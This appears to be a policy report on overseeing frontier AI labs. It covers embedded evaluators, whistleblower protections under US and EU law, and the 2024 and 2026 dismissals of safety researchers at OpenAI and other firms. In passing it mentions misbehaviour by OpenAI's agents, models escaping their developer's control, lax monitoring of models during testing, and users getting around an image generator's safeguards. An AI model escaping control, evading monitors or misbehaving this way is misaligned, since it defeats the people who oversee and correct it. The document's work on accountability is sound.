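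Labs can also limit the scope of an outside review, which is a less visible problem. OpenAI picks the training run that METR studies and the tests that Transluce reviews. At Anthropic, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been an innocent reason, but the division of computing power is one of the few ways to measure whether a company's use of resources matches its stated priorities.

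The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar limit in April. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), it could not properly test the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they worked.

As a partial solution, Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Such a list lets readers judge the lab's refusals without revealing its secrets. This works only if the evaluator knows what to ask for, so an embedded evaluator should start with an inventory of the lab's models, monitoring systems and internal uses of AI.

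The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the last objection. If evaluators see everything but can publish very little, the public gets a verdict from an organisation it didn't choose, and the lab gets a reassuring headline. METR's November assessment shows that this objection is partly right, but also that such a verdict can be worth having. Before the assessment, the public had only Anthropic's word on how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR's answer was less reassuring than Anthropic's published answer. The journalists Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, called the findings significant because most details about the technology and its risks come from the companies themselves.

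The case for embedded evaluators is weakest when their findings favor the lab. A company has little reason to fake an embarrassing finding, so readers can take one fairly seriously even if they can't see the evidence. When an evaluator reports that a risk is low but the lab has removed the reasoning from the published report, readers should ask whether a board committee, a regulator or a second evaluator has seen the full version.

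### When the evaluator becomes an insider

An evaluator with a company laptop and an account on the internal network is fully an insider. They could steal a training method, reveal one by accident or lose their password to a hacker. Their employer is another weak point because it holds notes and messages about the lab. METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems.

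At the most restricted of its six confidentiality levels, METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to each model only by a codename. METR also restricts the name of the developer. These rules make leaks less likely, but they also leave fewer colleagues who can check a finding. An evaluator should therefore ask the lab to approve at least one extra person whose only job is to review the team's work.

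Most of the controls that suit a lab's own staff also suit outside evaluators. Evaluators can test a model through an internal service that doesn't let them copy its weights, and sensitive records can stay on the lab's machines. This is compatible with the Forum's fifth condition, which requires the access that an evaluation needs, because no evaluation needs a private copy of the weights. Vetting should also match the level of access. OpenAI can screen Transluce's people for conflicts of interest, which is sensible, but it should have to give a reason for each rejection so that it can't quietly exclude critics.

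Export law could disrupt any of these arrangements. Apollo was founded in London, and an order like the one that locked out Anthropic's foreign staff in June would probably stop some of Apollo's evaluators from working.

Outside evaluators may work for rival labs, a problem that doesn't arise with ordinary employees. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it knows things about each company that would be valuable to the other. An evaluator can reveal a secret without handing over a document. If an evaluator at OpenAI looks at a chart and says "That's slower than I expected," people in the room may learn something about Anthropic. An evaluator that works for two rivals should use separate teams and wait some months before moving anyone between them. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which could provide this gap if they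 are long enough.

The other problem is that the lab can watch the people investigating it. A company laptop may record every file its user opens and every sentence of a draft. These logs would be useful evidence if an evaluator stole something, but they also let managers see which line of inquiry is getting close to a problem, and prepare an answer or remove a record before anyone asks for it. A lab should log evaluators' file transfers as it does everyone else's, but let them write notes on a system its managers can't read. The security team should need approval from a member of the board's safety committee to search an evaluator's activity.

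A lab will eventually suspect an evaluator of a leak. It should be able to suspend that person's access at once, because a leaked method can't be made secret again. But it should let the evaluator's organisation send a replacement and finish the report. Otherwise, a lab could easily end an investigation by accusing the evaluator.

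## Legal protection for employees who report safety concerns

Unlike outside evaluators, most employees can't negotiate in advance what happens if the lab accuses them of a leak. If a lab dismisses them for raising a concern, they depend on statutes written mostly for people who report lawbreaking. Before relying on one of these laws, an employee has to check whom it protects, what they may report and who may receive the report, because a mistake about any of these can leave them unprotected.

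### California's two laws

Most lab staff in California have to rely on *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), which covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute or regulation, even if the employee is wrong. The employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and may also testify before a public body that is holding an inquiry.

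The section doesn't cover dangers that involve no violation of the law. It also has an exception, in subsection (g), that allows employers to act against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information." Read literally, this would let a lab dismiss someone for including a training method in a report to the attorney general, even if the report exposed a crime. A careful employee would describe the violation and leave out the method, but that is hard when the method is the danger, as critics said of the technique in GPT-6 Astra.

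California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, added protection for "covered employees," whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate.

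SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition would not cover a model that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice.

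Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53, which will probably be more useful. The state can fine a large lab up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so the promises in that framework become legal duties. Staff outside the safety team can report the same violations under section 1102.5, but covered employees have an advantage because SB 53 has no exception for trade secrets and the state exempts their reports from its public-records law.

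*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who is eligible for whistleblower protection. This is a weakness because an engineer who trains a model or runs its servers may notice a problem before the safety team does.

### New York and the European Union

Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) names New York as the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects reports of a practice that a worker reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers former employees and individual contractors too. Workers may report to a supervisor or to a public body, including Congress. Before going to a public body, they normally have to try to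 tell the employer, unless the danger is imminent and serious or they expect the employer to destroy evidence. A researcher in a lab's New York office has broader protection than any California law offers.

Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive of 2019 has applied to violations of the AI Act under Article 87 of the act. The directive protects employees, former employees, the self-employed, and people who work for an employer's contractors and suppliers. It covers only breaches of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a serious danger may be a breach. Staff can report internally or go straight to the authorities, including through a reporting channel at the European Commission's AI Office.

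The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker can go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent, or that the authorities would probably not deal with the problem. None of the American laws discussed here has a similar rule. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it helps staff in Dublin or Paris far more than those in San Francisco or London.

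### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would be the first U.S. federal law written for AI whistleblowers, but it was still a bill in early December 2026. Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in the Senate on 15 May 2025. PolicySoup's page on the bill still listed it in committee in July 2026, and Bill Sponsor's page showed no action on the House version between its introduction and May 2026.

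In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. By mid-October the House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on the bill at the start of December, and it was unclear whether the final text would include the amendment.

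Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also cover reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and of any security lapse that might let someone steal leading AI technology. A security engineer who told Congress that a lab was guarding its model weights badly would have the same protection as a safety researcher who warned about the model.

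Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want changes. They object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" because a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the lab handled it badly. The lab could cite almost any response, however superficial, in its defence. This is a good criticism, and deleting the phrase would solve the problem. They also note that the bill doesn't cover violations of state law, although states have moved faster than Congress on AI.

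### Two laws about secrecy

A federal securities rule also limits a lab's power to enforce secrecy. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private as well as listed companies and protects any individual, including visiting evaluators. It would help someone who believed that a lab had lied to investors about its safety testing, but not someone whose concern had nothing to do with securities.

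The other law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), dates from 2016. It makes people immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if they sue the employee.

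An employee who gives the attorney general a secret training method as evidence of a crime is immune from a trade-secret suit over it, but the exception in section 1102.5 might still let the employer fire them. The safest first step is usually to see a lawyer, the only person outside the company and the government to whom section 1833(b) lets an employee show a secret.

### Who may receive a report

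The table sets out the main laws against retaliation by recipient. "Probably" and "unclear" mark points that the statutes don't settle.

| | California 1102.5 | California SB 53 | New York 740 | EU directive | Federal AI bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Workers, former workers, contractors and their staff | Employees and contractors, current or former |
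| **What they may report** | Lawbreaking | Catastrophic danger; violations of SB 53 | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific public danger | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal AI-related law; dangers the lab mishandled; security lapses |
| **Manager** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the internal channel | Yes |
| **Board** | Probably | Probably; large labs must also share anonymous reports with directors | Probably | Yes, if the internal channel leads there | Probably |
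| **Regulator** | Yes | State attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, usually after telling the employer | Yes | Yes |
| **Congress** | Yes, for an inquiry; otherwise unclear | Unclear | Yes, usually after telling the employer | Only on the same terms as the press | Yes |
| **Press** | No | No | No | Only if official channels fail or the danger is imminent | No |
| **Outside safety group** | No | No | No | Unclear | No |

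The EU entry for safety groups is unclear because the directive protects disclosures that make information public. An employee who sends a memo privately to one nonprofit may not be protected, even if they would be protected for publishing the same memo.

Suppose a lab in San Francisco switches off a monitor for a week, although its published framework says the monitor always runs. A safety researcher, a training engineer and an embedded evaluator each report this to the attorney general. Both California laws protect the researcher. Only section 1102.5 protects the engineer, who has to be careful about trade secrets. The evaluator works for another organisation, so neither law stops the lab from ending the evaluator's access. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the federal bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would protect the evaluator.

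### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for a complaint, so the result of a case often depends on who has to prove what. Under the test in most of these laws, the employee first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

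For clear and convincing evidence, courts require something close to "highly probable," though they don't attach a percentage to it. If a jury thought it 60% likely that a lab would have dismissed the employee even without the report, the lab would win under the ordinary civil standard but lose under this one.

SB 53 states the test in full. Grassley's bill adopts it by referring to an aviation law, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses the same procedure for people who report fraud at listed companies. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. California's Supreme Court settled which test applies to section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson said he had told the paint company's ethics hotline that his manager wanted him to mistint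 slow-selling paint so the company could avoid buying it back from a retailer. The company later dismissed him for poor performance. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) explains that the ruling made such claims harder for employers to defend against, because the court rejected an older federal test under which the employee must ultimately prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

New York's section 740 doesn't set out this two-step test. The EU directive is more favourable to employees. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to prove it had a justified reason. Gitau and colleagues want a weaker version in the federal bill, a presumption that would apply if the employer acted within 90 days of the report.

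A researcher might report a disabled monitor to the attorney general in March and lose her job in April for sending a draft outside the lab without permission. A message in which her manager calls the draft "a chance to deal with this" would probably be enough for the first step, linking her dismissal to her report. The lab's best reply would be records showing that it had dismissed other people who made the same mistake but hadn't complained. If it had only warned them, it would probably lose. To be able to defend its dismissals, a lab should therefore apply its document rules consistently from the start.

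Even a strong case can take years, and the lab may release several more models in that time. SB 53 lets a court grant temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the law, and requires the court to consider whether other staff will be afraid to speak. An appeal doesn't suspend that relief. The federal bill has no similar provision, but it offers reinstatement and double back pay to employees who win.

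Double back pay may be worth less than it sounds, because much of lab employees' compensation is in equity, which a court might not treat as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median compensation for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

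In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Within days, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company told former employees that they would keep their shares, and released them from the promise unless both sides had made it.

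In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about other OpenAI agreements. They said these agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

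SB 53 now bars labs from using contracts to block protected reports by covered employees, and under Grassley's bill employees could not waive their rights. Gitau and colleagues argue that these protections aren't enough, because an employee who reads a broad confidentiality clause and can't afford a lawyer may obey it even though no court would enforce it. They want Congress to ban such clauses outright, with a law modeled on the SEC rule. Labs could still protect real trade secrets, so the ban would do them little harm.

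Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies don't ban criticism about risks, or take away vested equity because of it.
2. Companies set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
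3. Companies let staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Companies don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the letter's fourth principle. He supported whistleblower protections in general, but argued that disclosing a lab's confidential information could be dangerous even with good motives. He also argued that the letter would let safety staff decide for themselves when to disclose it. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later publicise what they heard.

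Achiam's point about trust is strong, because safety researchers can't assess a product if nobody tells them about it. But the fourth principle applies only after other processes have failed, and the letter accepts that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. A lab that set up such a process would rarely face public disclosure. The letter is weaker on who decides that a process has failed. In practice the employee would decide, and they may be the person least able to judge impartially.

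OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the same month, Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that it would not use bans on criticism to discourage staff from speaking publicly about safety. Neither company promised to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information.

### Telling an outside safety group

The second principle includes independent organisations among the recipients, but American law generally doesn't protect an employee who sends one of them a document. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They had to ask for a promise because existing law probably wouldn't stop OpenAI from making similar dismissals.

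Charlie Bullock of LawAI knows of no law that protects disclosures to safety groups, and Nolan quotes him as saying that they "probably shouldn't be" protected. He added that this didn't settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees. He gave no reasons in that statement, but there are good ones. Any group can call itself a safety organisation, including one with weak security or links to a competitor. A state attorney general can keep an SB 53 report out of public records, but a nonprofit may have no legal duty to keep a stranger's document secret. An unlimited right to share would also make Achiam's prediction more likely to come true.

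Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that under voluntary oversight a lab shares what it wants and hides the rest. Protecting employees who report to the government only partly solves this. An official who receives a memo about looped transformers may have nobody on staff who can assess it, while nonprofit evaluators often have people who can. The agency may also have no power to act if the danger breaks no law.

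Gitau and colleagues would protect disclosures to the press, researchers or the public when earlier reports have brought no adequate action, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. Classified information would remain excluded. They acknowledge that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. The proposal is close to the EU rule, but it would also cover dangers that involve no violation of law.

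Intelligence staff have a much narrower right, since they may report secrets only to cleared recipients. Under a 1998 law, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, missed that deadline with a complaint about President Trump's phone call to Ukraine's president. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told the committees that a complaint existed without revealing its contents, and they received it about three weeks late.

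The intelligence whistleblower system protects employees poorly, especially when agencies retaliate through their security clearances. But someone outside the agency can lawfully read the whole complaint, including classified information, and has the power to demand answers. Employees at AI labs have nobody to report to who clearly has all three of the necessary authority, expertise and duty of confidentiality.

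Britain's whistleblower law lets the government name "prescribed persons" to whom workers can safely report concerns. Most are regulators, but the list includes the NSPCC, a children's charity, for concerns about child protection. A legislature could name a few AI evaluators in the same way, if they met a security standard, accepted a legal duty of confidentiality and had no ties to a competitor. The protection should cover evidence of danger but exclude weights and complete training recipes, which an evaluator can assess without holding a copy.

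Bullock is therefore right to oppose blanket protection, but protecting disclosures to a short list of named recipients would avoid most of the risks. Until a law does this, a lab could promise not to punish anyone for taking a safety concern to an approved reader who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Employees can also seek advice through the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Koch founded, which puts anonymous questions to independent experts as long as the questions contain no confidential information.

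### Do internal channels work?

Most employees who report a problem tell someone inside the company first. SB 53 requires large labs to let covered employees report catastrophic dangers and violations anonymously. The lab must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It may withhold a report from an officer or director accused in it, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

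The best evidence on hotlines comes from ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million reports from staff at American companies, using records from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines. Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller fines and settlements. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

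The study shows only a correlation, which may arise because staff at well-run companies trust the hotline more. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to rare, catastrophic failures. Still, the study is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign. NAVEX's typical client received about 1.6 reports per 100 employees in 2023, mostly about ordinary workplace matters. At that rate, a lab with 3,000 staff would get almost 50 a year. If it received only two, its managers should suspect that people don't know about the channel or are afraid to use it.

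A reporting channel is also useless if managers ignore the warnings they receive through it. Constantin reports that, according to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly to ship the models on time. The letter relies on reporting by The New York Times, and any warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. But if the account is right, the employees did what a lab would want them to, and a hotline leading back to the same executives wouldn't have helped. Serious warnings should go automatically to a board member, and whoever decides to carry on should have to reply in writing.

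Anonymity is hard to provide in a small team, because a detailed report may describe something that only three people know. A lab that logs its staff's activity could also use those logs to work out who wrote a report. The lab should forbid its security team from trying to identify the author, and have an outside firm receive the reports and remove identifying details.

Staff also need to know the rules before they have a concern to report. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared leading AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. A year later, the AI Whistleblower Initiative was still campaigning for labs to publish theirs. But a published policy doesn't guarantee that staff trust it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the researchers OpenAI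 dismissed say safety workers will now be afraid to raise concerns, and the company has defended its decision against that charge.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, because no lab appears to publish how many safety reports it receives or how many lead to a change. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the reports that covered employees have sent to that office. Reports made only inside a lab won't be included, so labs should publish those numbers themselves.

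## Investigating a suspected breach and deciding on dismissal

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 disagree about what the researchers did, which rules applied and why they lost their jobs. The company had a similar dispute in April 2024, and Google and xAI have had their own. Outsiders have seen little of the evidence in any of these cases, so most of what follows relies on the two sides' conflicting accounts.

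### The security memo and the shared document, 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak. Izmailov doesn't appear to have given his account publicly, but Aschenbrenner gave his to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024.

By his account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. After a major security incident, he sent it to members of the board. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8* quotes him as saying that HR gave him an official warning for sending it and called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

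Some months later a company lawyer questioned him about his views on security, the Superalignment team's "loyalty" to OpenAI, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman for a few days. OpenAI then searched his messages and files and found that he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that advanced AI would require.

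Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document. He says asking outsiders for feedback on safety ideas was normal at OpenAI, and that he removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing it. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. It also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he hadn't at first remembered who he had sent the document to. He says OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

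OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. It added that it had dealt with the incident the newspaper reported, a 2023 theft from its internal channels, before he joined. Aschenbrenner had described an incident during his time there, so the two sides may have been talking about different events.

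If his account is right, the most worrying part is that OpenAI questioned him about his loyalty before it found the document. An employer that searches long enough will usually find something to hold against an employee, as happened with Oppenheimer. But OpenAI may have had reasons for the search that he didn't know about or didn't mention.

In August 2024 Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, asked Altman to explain OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers, citing a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of what the company had done. Their letter addressed the company's general policies and didn't establish what had happened to Aschenbrenner.

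### The first reports in October 2026

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the second set of dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

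It is still unclear what kind of information this was. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which would normally mean the computing systems that train and run its models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) instead describes suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert. The risks differ, since a rival could copy a model design from a short message, while a diagram of a data centre might be more useful to a hacker.

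The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had disappearing messages turned on. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack and had publicly criticised the reported design of GPT-6 Astra. His messages with OpenAI's safety staff could therefore have been ordinary work, a leak or some of each.

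The disappearing messages don't show which, because many people who work on security turn the setting on for everything. It was still a poor choice for conversations about work, because a full record would now be the researchers' best defence. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave staff and outside investigators an approved channel that kept a record, which could have prevented the problem.

OpenAI also had reason to be nervous because, according to Free Press Journal, one of its engineers had recently been arrested and accused of bugging an executive meeting room. None of these reports connects the three dismissed researchers to that case.

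### Three explanations

The researchers said nothing publicly for a week. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, and each added a short explanation on X.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company's head of safety told him in a meeting that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

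Mikita Balesni was working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations.

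Jasmine Wang's case is different because the reason OpenAI gave her didn't involve sharing anything. She co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe to use. An executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't, and the executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. She accidentally opened a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

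The three also deny leaking the news about Astra's design to The Information. They point out that the article undermined their own work on limits between companies, which is a reasonable argument about motive but not proof. They mention rumours about a "shared board-level memo" and say OpenAI never raised this with them.

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Korbak's job, since METR and Redwood worked from OpenAI's internal records and somebody had to help them. The researchers presumably mean that they shared nothing without authority, and the main dispute is whether they had it.

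### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded on 9 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes its statement that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers disclosed. The company denied retaliation, saying, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." It also praised the three for their willingness to speak up.

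OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations, but gave no specifics. It didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, although Korbak says he was told METR was the reason. Both accounts could be true if his messages to METR were one of several reasons for his dismissal, but in that case OpenAI should have told him the others.

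The denial of retaliation also doesn't settle the question. If an employee raises a concern by sending a draft to an outside evaluator, a company can dismiss the employee and truthfully say that it punished the sharing and not the concern. A better test is whether OpenAI has treated similar sharing the same way when the document contained no criticism. OpenAI can check this in its own records, but outsiders can't.

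The timing fits several explanations. The dismissals came in the same week as the California attorney general's subpoena and, according to Nolan, OpenAI's announcement that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. A company under such pressure might want fewer people talking to outsiders. The Astra story had also appeared exactly a month earlier, and a leak investigation that began that day could plausibly have taken a month.

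### Congress and the weeks afterwards

Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote on the first day that "this looks like they're firing whistleblowers." Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quotes a campaigner making a similar charge against Altman. Neither had seen the evidence, and the researchers hadn't yet spoken. Charlie Bullock of LawAI was wiser to withhold judgement until more was known.

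Casar's later letter was more useful. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answer to that would begin to show how consistently OpenAI applies its rules. As members of the minority party, they can't compel OpenAI to answer, but a lawsuit or a regulator's subpoena could.

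The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. But METR was one of the four evaluators whose agreements OpenAI announced in November, although with much narrower access than Altman had promised.

### The Anthropic whistleblower

While OpenAI was defending the dismissals, CBS News was running a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who had repeated a warning in testimony. The whistleblower was very probably Jacob Coxon, who resigned rather than being dismissed. He left in September 2026 after three years of pretraining work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter on X. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that the letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped unite three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill.

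The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that Coxon would testify to the City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had invited AI whistleblowers to speak while the council considered a package of AI bills.

Coxon warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. That is an opinion about where the technology is going, and he didn't need a confidential document to express it. "Whistleblower" is therefore a loose description, and his case is little evidence of how Anthropic would treat an employee who sent a draft to METR. It does show that staff who can afford to resign can reach a huge audience without revealing a secret. But they also lose access to the evidence that would show whether their warning is right.

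### Earlier cases at Google, xAI and Microsoft

Google's disputes began earlier, in November 2020, when the company told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying. In early December Google said it was accepting her resignation, while she says it fired her. The following February, Google announced new procedures for reviewing research and handling departures but kept the findings of its internal inquiry private, so staff who doubted the company's version could not check whether the inquiry supported it.

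Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, used a script to search her own work messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. Google locked her account, investigated for about five weeks and dismissed her, saying she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Her case shows that gathering evidence for a complaint can also be a serious security violation.

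In 2022 Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient and had published transcripts of his conversations with it. Google said it had reviewed his claims extensively, found them baseless, and dismissed him for persistently breaking its data security rules. Most experts agreed that his claims about LaMDA were baseless. Google put him on paid leave for several weeks before deciding, which was more careful than calling him into an unexpected meeting with a security guard.

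xAI's dispute with Benjamin De Kraker, one of its engineers, was over trivial information. In February 2025, he posted a personal ranking of AI models for coding that included the unreleased Grok 3. He says xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job because it confirmed that Grok 3 existed. Elon Musk had already discussed the model in public. De Kraker chose to resign.

Cases that a lab handles well are much harder to find, partly because an employee whose manager listens has no reason to call a reporter. The closest documented example comes from Microsoft, which sells products built on OpenAI's models, and it ended fairly well only after the employee wrote to a regulator. Shane Jones, an engineering manager, found in December 2023 that users could get around the safeguards on an image generator. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete a public letter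 about the problem. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. Within days, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, and he still had his job.

### The same questions for each case

The table compares the five dismissals with the most detailed public accounts. Izmailov isn't in it because nearly every answer would be "unknown".

| Question | Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Mitchell, Google, 2021 |
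|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a written rule? | Unclear; he says such sharing was normal | OpenAI says yes; he says policy for the investigation was still being written | OpenAI says yes; he says he followed the norms of the time | OpenAI says yes; she says she had permission, then asked to end it | Google says yes |
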